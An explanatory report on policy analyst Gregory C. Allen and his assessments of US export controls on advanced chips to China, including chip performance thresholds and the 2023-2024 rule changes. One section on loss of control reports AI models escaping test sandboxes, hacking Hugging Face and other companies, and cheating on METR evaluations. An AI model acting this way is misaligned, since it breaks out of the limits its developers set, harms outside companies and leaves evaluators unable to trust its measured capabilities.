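# Gregory C. Allen's analysis of US chip export controls on China

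## Who is Gregory C. Allen, and how does he see the risks of AI?

Gregory C. Allen is a policy analyst in Washington who works on artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and military technology. He is best known for his studies of the export controls that the United States imposed on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022, and of later changes to them. An export control bars the sale of listed goods or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence for it. Before studying these controls, Allen worked on AI strategy at the Department of Defense. His interest in chips comes from his expectation that military power in this century will depend on leadership in AI.

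### Career

Allen studied political science at Washington University in Saint Louis and then took a joint master's degree in public policy and business at Harvard. Much of his early work was in industry. He held jobs at Samsung, the robot maker iRobot, the consulting firm Avascent and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *Gregory C. Allen*, a profile from his time at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence. He also led market analysis and competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin.

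He began publishing on AI and security in the same years. With Taniel Chan he wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for the US intelligence services' research agency. It argued that AI's military potential was comparable to that of nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology, and that the US government should aim to keep its technological lead, support peaceful uses and manage catastrophic risks. As an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, he wrote or co-wrote seven reports. One of them, *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), listed semiconductors among the weaknesses of China's AI sector more than three years before the US government acted on that weakness.

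Allen joined the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in September 2019, according to the CNAS announcement *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (Stevens, 2019). He later became its director of strategy and policy. In April 2022 he moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, to direct its AI Governance Project. A year later Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, committed $5 million to a new centre for AI and advanced technologies there. CSIS named Allen the centre's founding director, to recruit and lead its research staff (CSIS, 2023).

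In November 2025, CSIS gave that post to Aalok Mehta, who had worked on policy at Google and OpenAI (CSIS, 2025). Allen stayed on as a senior adviser and kept hosting the centre's podcast until April 16, 2026, when he announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He then founded Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. He writes its newsletter and hosts a weekly show, The AI Power Podcast.

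*Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker profile from the chip industry conference SEMICON Taiwan, quotes The Economist's description of his CSIS reports as "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy." The profile is promotional, but the description points to a difficulty in reading his work. Allen often explains what officials were trying to achieve, and readers can easily mistake the explanation for his own advice. In *Advanced Technology*, his September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he noted that CSIS takes no policy positions and that the views were his own.

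### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The Department of Defense set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to adopt AI across the armed forces faster than the services were doing on their own. Its early projects included software to predict helicopter faults and map wildfires. In 2022 the department merged it into a larger office for data and AI.

In his first post, according to Government Executive, Allen advised on the department's AI strategy and handled relations with industry and universities, market research, legislative affairs and public affairs. His second post was broader. CSIS (2022) credited him with overseeing how the department developed and implemented its AI strategy, pushing through policy and personnel reforms, developing mechanisms for AI governance and ethics, and leading frequent talks with governments and militaries in Europe and the Indo-Pacific,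 including China's. He did not head the center or run its technical projects.

Those credits come from an employer's announcement of a new hire, and two of them need explaining. The department released its first AI strategy in February 2019, seven months before Allen arrived, so his part was in carrying it out and developing it further. He had co-written a commentary on the strategy while at CNAS. The ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020 also came from elsewhere, in this case an outside advisory board. CSIS says Allen developed "mechanisms" for governance and ethics, which fits the work of turning such principles into procedure.

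Hiring reform seems to have frustrated him. He later told senators that the department had focused on special authorities for recruiting AI specialists and put too little effort into what happened to them afterwards. He said the few experts who did serve too often spent their time fighting the bureaucracy, and that the promotion system gave little credit for skill with data or software.

### Falling behind

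Allen writes about four dangers from AI, some at much greater length than others: the United States could lose its military lead, military AI systems could fail or behave unsafely, people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and developers could lose control of their own systems.

Allen gives the most attention to the risk that the US will lose its military lead. In December 2023 the Senate held a forum on AI and national security, one of a series that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened to prepare legislation. In his written statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Allen called leadership in AI the foundation of military power in the 21st century. For decades, he wrote, US technological superiority had been so decisive that people took it for granted, but "that is no longer a safe assumption."

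China is not the main obstacle in the statement. Allen located the problem inside the Pentagon, whose policies and processes, he argued, did more to hold back military AI than any limit of the technology. He asked Congress for changes in four areas:

- **Shared computing.** Each weapons programme pays for its own computers, so operations centres fill up with one-of-a-kind systems that struggle to exchange data. Allen wanted common infrastructure for the whole department, or at least for each service, on the model of the Air Force's Platform One.
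- **Permanent programmes.** AI projects outside the services' regular budget lines tend to wither after the development stage. He proposed picking a few applications, informed by the war in Ukraine, and funding them properly. His example was cheap autonomous systems that a force can afford to lose.
- **Feedback from the field.** Budget and staffing rules make it hard for the commands that run operations to test new systems or to hand over the data that AI needs.
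- **Careers.** Military and civilian staff should be able to win promotion through technical skill in AI.

Each of these proposals is meant to reduce delay. None specifically addresses the danger that a military AI system might fail or attack the wrong target, although Allen did describe his Pentagon job as speeding up the "ethical and safe" adoption of the technology. The third proposal comes closest. Its testing and feedback would also improve safety, since a system that has never handled real operational data is likely to be unreliable as well as late, but Allen argued for them as a way to get useful systems sooner.

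His position on unsafe weapons is therefore less developed than his years of work on military AI ethics would suggest, though he has continued to discuss the subject. *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, a March 2026 digest of the technology newsletter Stratechery, lists Thompson's interview with Allen about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was then in a standoff with the Pentagon. They discussed autonomous weapons and the comparison between AI and nuclear arms, which Allen had first drawn in 2017.

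### Safety as a set of brakes

Allen's most detailed writing on AI safety in the narrower sense is about government testing. In July 2024 he hosted Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. That October, CSIS published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), in which Allen and his colleague Georgia Adamson advised ten governments and blocs on how their new institutes should work together.

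The report limits "AI safety" to systems at or beyond the state of the art, with risks ranging from deepfakes to bioterrorism. It divides the technical research into three problems: assurance (understanding why a model behaves as it does), robustness (keeping it reliable in adverse conditions) and specification (designing it to produce the results its makers intended). It also includes the procedures companies use to test, document and monitor their models.

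They argued for funding this work mainly on economic grounds. They used a comparison from risk management, that brakes slow a car down but no one would dare to drive fast without them. In their view, safety work makes the public trust AI, trust leads people to adopt it, and adoption drives innovation. They hoped that safety institutes might become like the US road safety agency, whose five-star crash ratings carmakers use in their advertising. They also advised the institutes to change their rhetoric from "doom and gloom" to a message about trust and adoption, which they considered "far more politically salient."

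This was shrewd political advice, because the international summits on AI were already turning from safety towards investment, and an institute that promised growth had a better chance of keeping its budget. But the argument doesn't fully account for risks to people who don't use AI. A driver wants good brakes because the driver is in the car. When someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, the victims are mostly people who never bought or used the model, so the need to keep customers' trust gives the developer only a weak reason to prevent it. Crash ratings have the same limit, since they mainly measure how well a car protects the people inside it. Microsoft, which sells AI products and would welcome this argument, paid for the report, though that does not make the argument wrong.

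Allen and Adamson were also concerned with national advantage. One of their three reasons for the network was that it would extend US leadership, since any common safety norms would mostly affect US companies. They pointed out that the European Union had to finish codes of practice for the largest models by May 2025, and that belonging to the network alongside the EU would let Washington influence them. China was not among the ten members. Allen and Adamson favoured admitting more countries if each could show enough technical expertise to contribute.

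### Misuse and loss of control

Allen has addressed misuse mostly through conversations with specialists. *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, an episode of his former CSIS podcast, covered the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyberspace. Weight theft is relevant to chip controls because a government that steals weights gets the product of thousands of chips without having to buy the chips for training.

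Allen has followed the debate about losing control of AI since at least 2023. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Allen discussed how the debate had changed since then in *AI Warnings Changed Everything*, an episode of the CSIS podcast The Truth of the Matter. His own October 2024 report contains no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. The closest it comes is a remark that safety lets people "pause, stop, or change course as needed." Early in 2026, on the AI Policy Podcast, he interviewed two writers of the second International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts from 30 countries assessed the capabilities and risks of advanced models.

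The subject became news in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company was testing it, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to cheat so often in tests by the evaluation group METR that METR could not say with confidence how capable it was. Anthropic had already disclosed in April that an early version of its Mythos model got out of a sandbox, though the testers had told it to try.

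Allen and his co-host, Adam Goodwin, led that week's episode of The AI Power Podcast with the Hugging Face attack, ahead of the release of a new Chinese model and a speech in which Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI. They returned to the attack two episodes later because three leading laboratories had by then disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real companies. The show listed these escapes under AI risks in cyber and biology, alongside Chinese models and the US government's search for a regulatory framework. Allen was treating a model that acts against its developer's wishes as a security problem for governments, like hacking by people.

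Allen's attention has clearly shifted. In 2024 he wanted less talk of doom, but by 2026 he was opening his show with an AI system that had attacked a company unprompted. This is weak evidence that his priorities changed, because events had changed too and a weekly news programme had little choice but to cover them. He still introduces The AI Power Podcast with the claim that AI is reshaping "every dimension of national power." He has written far less about loss of control than about military competition. He has made detailed proposals for the Pentagon, but has published no comparably detailed estimate of how likely loss of control is, or plan for preventing it. He seems to take the danger seriously but rank it below falling behind China, though that ranking is an inference from where he has put his effort.

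### From AI to chips

If military power depends on AI and the US lead is no longer safe, the US can speed up its own AI development or slow down its rival's. Allen's advice to the Senate was about speeding up the US, while export controls are a way to slow down a rival. Chips are a better target for these controls than most other ingredients of AI, such as ideas, which spread through published papers, and researchers, who change jobs. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make, and a leading AI model needs thousands of them.

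The reasoning also rests on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes commercial technology available to its armed forces. A US official therefore cannot safely approve a sale just because the buyer is a civilian company, since the military may end up using the same chips or the models trained on them. Allen treated China's military technology and US export controls as a single subject in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China. His 2022 report, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, explained what he believed the Biden administration was trying to do with the controls of that October.

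The case for chip controls therefore rests mainly on the first of Allen's four dangers. Refusing to sell chips to China may delay a Chinese weapon, but it does nothing about a model that escapes from an American laboratory and little about a criminal who rents a model online. Allen has looked to testing, security and cooperation among governments to address those dangers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It lists goods by technical performance and states which destinations require a licence. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses applications by default, which makes the requirement close to a ban. Its Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive US technology, and the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, which can include chips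 made in Taiwan. The rules change often. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which BIS saw a high risk of diversion. It also restricted sales to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Export controls work best at a chokepoint, a step in chip production that a few firms or countries dominate, so that others can be cut off. The main example is chipmaking equipment. Without the best machines, a factory struggles to reach the newest process nodes. These are generations of chipmaking technology named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones. For finished chips, regulators look at computing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other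 chips, which matters when thousands work together. They also control high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that leading AI chips need.

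## What did his 2022 report say the chip controls were meant to do?

On September 1, 2022, news emerged that the US government had barred Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that design the leading AI chips, from selling their best chips to China. The full rule followed on October 7. Many critics attacked the September limits in the weeks between, and Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which CSIS published that October, opens with their argument.

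The critics said that Chinese designers of AI chips had few customers because Nvidia and AMD sold better products, and that they could not improve their products because they had few customers. A ban on the American chips, they argued, would break this cycle. Chinese data centres would suffer at first, but the money they had spent on Nvidia chips would go to Chinese designers, who could then grow and catch up. The sums were large, since Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China by one brokerage estimate that Allen cited. CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia chips, helped Nvidia keep its customers. A customer who leaves Nvidia has to solve many hard problems that CUDA already solves, and the ban gave Chinese companies a reason to share that work and build a rival.

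Allen accepted this reasoning but objected that it applied to only part of the policy. He wrote that the September limits would have made no sense as the only step, and that the October rule supplied the rest of the policy.

### Four linked restrictions

Allen described four restrictions, each of which closes a route by which Chinese firms could have escaped the one before.

The first covers finished chips. Nobody may sell a high-end AI chip to a customer in China without a licence, even if the customer is an American company with a data centre there. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. The foreign direct product rule prevents Chinese buyers from simply switching to a non-American supplier. Allen gave the threshold as 300 trillion operations per second (300 TOPS) together with an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. He thought the White House had added the interconnect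 condition to catch chips that work together in data centres, while leaving China free to buy powerful chips for single machines such as game consoles.

His first number is a simplification. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, BIS multiplied a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation:

bit length × TOPS ≥ 4,800

The limit is 300 TOPS at 16 bits, a common precision for training AI models, and 600 TOPS at 8 bits. A chip that handled only 8-bit numbers, at 400 TOPS, would score 3,200 and fall outside the rule, although Allen's version would cover it. His interconnect figure matches the rule's text, which counts traffic in both directions and excludes links to the chip's working memory. The rule applies only to chips that meet both conditions, so a designer could comply by lowering just one of the two figures, as Nvidia soon did with the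 chips it redesigned for China.

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own, so the second restriction concerns chip design software, known as electronic design automation. The three companies that lead that market all have headquarters in the United States, though Siemens of Germany owns one of them. By Allen's account, the new rule mainly restricts the manufacture of chips designed with the software, although his heading describes a cut-off of the software itself. The 28 or so Chinese organisations already on the Entity List faced a presumption of denial when they tried to buy the software. The new rule bars factories outside China from making high-end AI chips for any Chinese designer if the design used American software or the manufacturing would use American machines, which every advanced factory has. Pirating the software therefore helps a designer little,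 because only factories in China could make the chip, and those were well behind. Similar measures had already forced HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, out of the market for several years.

Allen wrote that the US government meant to put the 28 listed "firms" out of business. The list in the rule includes chip designers such as Phytium, but also four universities and seven national supercomputing centres. Losing foreign suppliers could weaken these institutions but is unlikely to bankrupt them.

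A chip designer could still turn to a factory inside China, so the third restriction, on chipmaking equipment, is meant to keep those factories from advancing. Allen gave thresholds of 16 nm for logic chips, which do the computing; 18 nm for DRAM, or short-term memory; and 128 layers for NAND, or long-term storage. An exporter needs a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to a Chinese factory if it knows that the factory makes chips at or beyond those limits. A separate list names certain advanced machines that need a licence for any destination in China. Allen explained both parts of the rule, but a reader who saw only his thresholds could miss that the same older machine may be legal for one Chinese factory and illegal for another.

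The rule also requires Americans to get a licence before they ship, arrange or service even foreign-made items for the advanced factories. Allen expected this to hurt, because chipmaking machines need constant repair and advice from the companies that built them. He believed the United States was trying to shut down the 14 nm production line of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, and the best lines of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. SMIC instead went on to make 7 nm chips. Allen had warned, however, that Chinese firms had been buying far more machines than they currently needed, and that nobody yet knew what the stockpile would allow them to do.

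The fourth restriction is meant to keep China from building its own chipmaking machines by blocking the American components they would need. It covers any item subject to US export regulations if the seller knows the item will go into developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China. This is broader than Allen's description, which limited the rule to items on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of controlled goods. Allen considered these components the most durable of the American advantages, since China would have to repeat seven decades of industrial work.

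So a ban on Nvidia's chips still sends customers to Chinese designers, but the designers need factories, the factories need machines and the machines need parts. This is a good answer to the critics of the September limits, provided that all four restrictions hold. It is a weaker answer to a different criticism from the same month. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) objected to limits on older chipmaking equipment, arguing that they would hurt American suppliers and might not slow Chinese innovation much. Someone who held that view would have thought worse of the policy after October 7.

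### What Allen thought the policy was for

In his best-known phrase, Allen described what the Biden administration was doing to large parts of China's technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill." BIS described the purpose differently in the rule, writing that it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and for intelligence work and surveillance. It also wrote that China's ability to make advanced computing chips at home would itself be contrary to US interests, which partly supports Allen's reading. But he inferred the intent to kill from the rule's probable effects on companies such as SMIC and YMTC, and a government can accept those effects without seeking them.

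Other writers have since treated the inference as fact. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), by three of his CSIS colleagues, takes its list of the administration's "strategic goals" from Allen's report. This is easy to do because Allen several times puts quotation marks around his own paraphrase of what he takes officials to mean, as in "enough is enough."

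Allen saw two breaks with earlier policy. The United States had tried to keep China about two process nodes behind, but now it wanted to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level. He also said the administration intended to keep the limits on AI chips fixed as the rest of the world advanced, so that a modest gap in 2022 would widen every year.

Allen wrote that the controls covered all of China because narrower bans had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the Chinese military. The university bought them through shell companies and kept building world-leading supercomputers with them. Allen concluded that only ending all sales of such chips to China would work. The government's own explanation was very similar. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion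 made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses and so weakened the existing controls.

Allen himself called the policy "an astutely targeted step forward" for US security and technology leadership. The controls applied to all of China, but he considered them targeted because the restricted products made up a small part of the demand for chips. The United States was not trying to cause a recession in China, as it had tried to do in Russia earlier that year. He saw the controls as a complement to the CHIPS and Science Act, which committed $52.7 billion to the American semiconductor industry.

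His recommendations come in a closing list of gaps. Three of them concern the design of the policy:

- **Legacy chips.** The rule left older chips almost untouched, and China could seek leverage there instead. Cars, aircraft and washing machines still depend on them, and China's share of world chipmaking capacity had grown from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021, mostly at older nodes. Allen wanted the government to study whether this needed a response.
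- **Open-source chip design.** Free design tools could give China a way around the second restriction, and Shenzhen's city government was already subsidising companies that bought open-source or Chinese alternatives. Allen suspected that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding technology of this kind, and wanted it to redirect any such programmes. He admitted that the public descriptions were too thin to be sure.
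- **Allies.** Washington had consulted its allies but acted alone. Taiwan said its companies would comply, but Allen thought the policy also needed Europe, Japan and South Korea. He approved of the rule's softer treatment of foreign-owned factories in China, which he expected to help win over South Korea.

The rest of the list is about enforcement: foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, the slow Entity List and the small resources of BIS. The report discloses funding from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

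### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Allen answered the critics in 2022 with an argument about how the restrictions fit together. His November 2024 study of the chipmaking equipment industry, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, uses data to examine the claim that controls weaken the United States by driving China to replace American technology. He wrote it with support from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

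Allen's first reply is that China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors came before the controls. China called for it in a 2006 plan. In 2015, its Made in China 2025 roadmap set targets including a 30 percent domestic share of equipment for the 20–14 nm nodes by 2025, and Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, by 2030. The current era of controls began later, in April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, also describes Xi Jinping's demand for self-reliance as older than the chip controls.

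Allen then looked at industries without controls. The United States never restricted the machines for making solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. Tesla trained a Chinese supply chain for electric cars that now serves Tesla's competitors. Allen did not claim that export controls would have prevented either outcome. He argued that China can catch up whether or not there are controls, and that the difficulty of the technology seems to predict China's progress better than the presence of controls does.

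Allen found that Chinese suppliers provided 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, though the research firm Bernstein put the share nearer 15 percent. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment firms had risen sharply since 2015, but it had grown somewhat more slowly since 2021. If the controls had set off a boom, one would expect faster growth. Allen offered two explanations. The 2022 and 2023 controls may have cut Chinese firms off from foreign parts and experts, or Chinese chipmakers may have stockpiled so much foreign equipment that they temporarily needed less from local suppliers. He said the data were inconclusive and left out Huawei, whose equipment subsidiaries publish no figures.

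Allen accepted that US controls had increased China's desire for self-sufficiency. The ZTE case shocked Chinese leaders, and in 2019 YMTC had more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US control yet applied to it. But he argued that this desire was not enough to produce working machines.

This concession weakens his comparison of growth before and after the controls. If companies like YMTC were already preparing for a cut-off in 2019, the years before October 2022 do not show how China behaves when it feels safe from one. Sales figures for foreign toolmakers have a similar problem. The three largest American suppliers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, but Allen attributed this mainly to customers buying early, which may reduce later sales.

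The study's clearest evidence of harm concerns American jobs. In 2016, those three suppliers' sales in China were about 1.1 times the value of all such equipment exported there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because the companies were shipping more from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Early controls often applied only to goods leaving the United States, so companies could legally avoid them by moving production abroad. Allen concluded that partial controls do nearly as much harm as strict ones but bring few of the benefits.

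For his last argument, Allen imagined the United States offering to sell China nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and go on funding its own shipyards, and nobody would expect the sales to protect the American lead. He concluded that no US policy could persuade China to give up its goal, so governments should make that goal as expensive and complicated as possible to reach. The comparison fits the Chinese state, which would be the only buyer of submarines, better than it fits the companies that buy chipmaking equipment, which want the best machines they can get.

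Some of Allen's colleagues at CSIS have made the most detailed case against him, and those buyers are central to it. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (March 2026), Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell accept that China's drive for self-reliance is decades old. But they argue that it disappointed for most of that time because Chinese companies preferred better foreign products and resisted pressure to buy local ones, and that the controls changed this by making foreign supply unsafe to rely on. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. They also cite a forecast that Chinese firms would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

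If these figures are right, Allen's data ended just before the surge. They also fit his stockpiling explanation, since buyers would purchase more local machines once they had stockpiled foreign ones. Shivakumar and colleagues write that the 35 percent share beat a Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent, but the 30 percent target that Allen quotes was for equipment at 20–14 nm, and they concede that the gains probably came from older nodes. They also link the controls to a 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022, although the October rule was in force for less than three months of that year.

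The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations, objects mainly to the first of the four restrictions. Its 2025 paper *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* calls the policy on AI chips largely a failure from the start. It argues that American companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research, and that the ban gives their Chinese rivals a motive and a market. Its main example is Huawei, which lost access to Taiwanese factories, took about two years to move production of its Ascend AI chip to mainland China, and has improved the chip since. Yet ITIF supports allied limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." It therefore agrees with Allen about what matters most in the supply chain. The paper also reports a Chinese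 state chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, which supports his point about timing.

In September 2026, Wessner returned to the subject on his own in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. He argued that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that the United States should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Allen had praised much the same pairing in 2022. The investment has since faltered, and by March 2026 most of the research money in the CHIPS Act was on hold, according to Shivakumar and colleagues.

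The evidence shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, which is much older, but did change how Chinese companies buy. It is harder to say how much they sped China up, because subsidies, stockpiling and the controls all grew together, and there is no way to observe what China would have done without the controls. The closest thing to a comparison comes from toolmakers, who told CSIS that their sales in China were rising but would have risen much faster if Chinese customers had not been designing out their products. These companies know the market well, but they also want looser rules.

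Market share is also a poor measure of whether the controls achieved their purpose. A Chinese toolmaker gains share when the law removes its foreign rivals, even if its machines are worse, and Beijing has reportedly told companies to buy less advanced domestic products. China could therefore become more self-sufficient while falling further behind in AI, which would count as success by the aims Allen described. Shivakumar and colleagues themselves say that the controls have kept China from moving past 7 nm in the near term.

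China's gains may have another cause. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, credited the controls with slowing China's chip industry but warned that older chipmaking equipment was helping it narrow the gap in AI hardware. On this view, the problem is what the rules still allow, which is a reason to tighten them. Wessner favours narrower controls and more spending at home, and rising Chinese market shares are compatible with either view.

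## How did he judge the rule changes of 2023, 2024 and after?

Allen has welcomed most of the tightening since 2022, but has complained that it came late and left too much out. He explained why in a December 2023 interview with The Wire China. The United States could sensibly sell China almost everything and let American companies spend the profits on staying ahead, he said, or sell almost nothing, so that China would lack the tools to replace American technology. But he saw no logic in signalling that it meant to hold China back while still selling it much of what it needed, because that gave China both the motive and the means to do without American suppliers. He thought the original October 2022 rule had this effect, as did much of the first Trump administration's policy.

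### The A800 and the October 2023 rule

Officials knew that the 2022 rule's limits on processing power and interconnect speed would block Nvidia's A100 and upcoming H100, and they expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100 from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed legal by reaching only one of the limits, according to government sources Allen cites in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, March 2025).

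They did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia builds its chips with spare circuits and tiny electrical fuses so that a manufacturing defect does not have to ruin the whole chip. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, required some redesign.

Nvidia's published specifications show why selling the A800 to China was legal. The A100 and the A800 both perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so both score 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. But the A100's links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the interconnect limit, while the A800's carry only 400.

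In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect condition. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), described two measures, either of which could now restrict a chip. Total processing performance is essentially the 2022 score under a new name, and the limit stayed at 4,800. Performance density is new:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

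The October 2023 rule restricts smaller chips that score at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. The A800 exceeds both limits, since its score of 4,992 divided by its area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of about 6.04. BIS added the density measure to stop future workarounds. If Nvidia had split the A800 into two chips of half the size, each would have scored only 2,496, but the density would still have been about 6.04.

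| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

BIS also created a lower tier for chips just under the limits. Export Compliance Daily gave its boundaries as a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters of these chips must notify BIS, which then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The new rule also extended the controls to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which Allen had listed as a gap in 2022.

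Allen told The Wire China that the Commerce Department had done "a lot to plug the hole on the chips side." He was less accurate about the H20, which Nvidia designed in response. He placed it at the top of the lower tier, where officials could block a large order. By Nvidia's figures, the H20 falls just below that tier on both measures, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS. Because BIS no longer limited interconnect speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 links more than twice as fast as the A800's. Allen was right that the H20 was worse than the H800 for most purposes, but it was well suited to running finished models, and Nvidia reportedly shipped a million to China in 2024.

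He later criticized the 2023 rule mainly for its timing. Former officials told him that the administration had understood the A800 problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in those twelve months, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI. Tencent said it had bought enough A800s and H800s for several years.

### Huawei's phone and the equipment controls

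On August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Chinese state media called the phone proof that the sanctions had failed. Allen responded that October with a CSIS paper, *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

He pointed out that SMIC had been selling simple 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining since at least July 2022, before the Biden administration's controls existed, so the phone was not evidence that SMIC had reached 7 nm in spite of them. It was still awkward for the policy, because it showed that the limits on American parts and repairs had not shut SMIC's advanced lines and that SMIC had learned to make a much harder chip.

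Allen traced this to several weaknesses in the equipment controls. When the Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it promised to refuse only items "uniquely required" for 10 nm chips and below. Very few machines fit that description, because a chipmaker can reuse as much as 90 percent of its equipment from one node to the next. Exporters truthfully said so in their applications, and the Commerce Department approved nearly $42 billion in licences for SMIC's suppliers in about six months. The 2022 rule was much stricter, but large parts of it applied only if the seller knew what the buyer would do with a machine. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the alternatives to American tools, didn't introduce their own controls until summer 2023. China's imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5.0 billion in 2023.

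He recommended bringing in South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole European Union, and giving BIS more money and better intelligence, so that the United States would get more benefit from controls whose downsides it already faced. He also wrote that only sudden restrictions on all of China, imposed jointly by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, offered a clear path to closing SMIC's advanced factories. He was assessing what closing them would take, and he thought the case for doing it depended on whether SMIC had broken the law or merely used loopholes.

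The BIS update later that month partly addressed this. It extended US authority over machines with American content, which blocked some Dutch sales of immersion lithography machines, the kind SMIC uses to print 7 nm chips. Allen called this "a big deal" that would make SMIC's existing plant harder to expand but would not close it.

The later figures suggest that he had overestimated SMIC. In 2023 he wrote that it would probably soon be able to make 35,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are printed) a month at 7 nm. By March 2025 his sources put the number at 20,000. SMIC had plenty of lithography machines but was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection, so the US controls had limited its output without stopping it. Only about 20 percent of its large AI chips fully worked. These figures partly support Raimondo, who said after the launch that there was "no evidence"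 China could make 7 nm chips at scale, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*.

Allen has sometimes overstated how far SMIC fell short of its plans. In December 2024 he wrote that the company had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, but his own 2023 report gave the target for its 7 nm plant as 35,000 a month.

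### December 2024: memory, machines and the Entity List

On December 2, 2024, seven weeks before leaving office, the Biden administration published more than 200 pages of new controls. Allen assessed them in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

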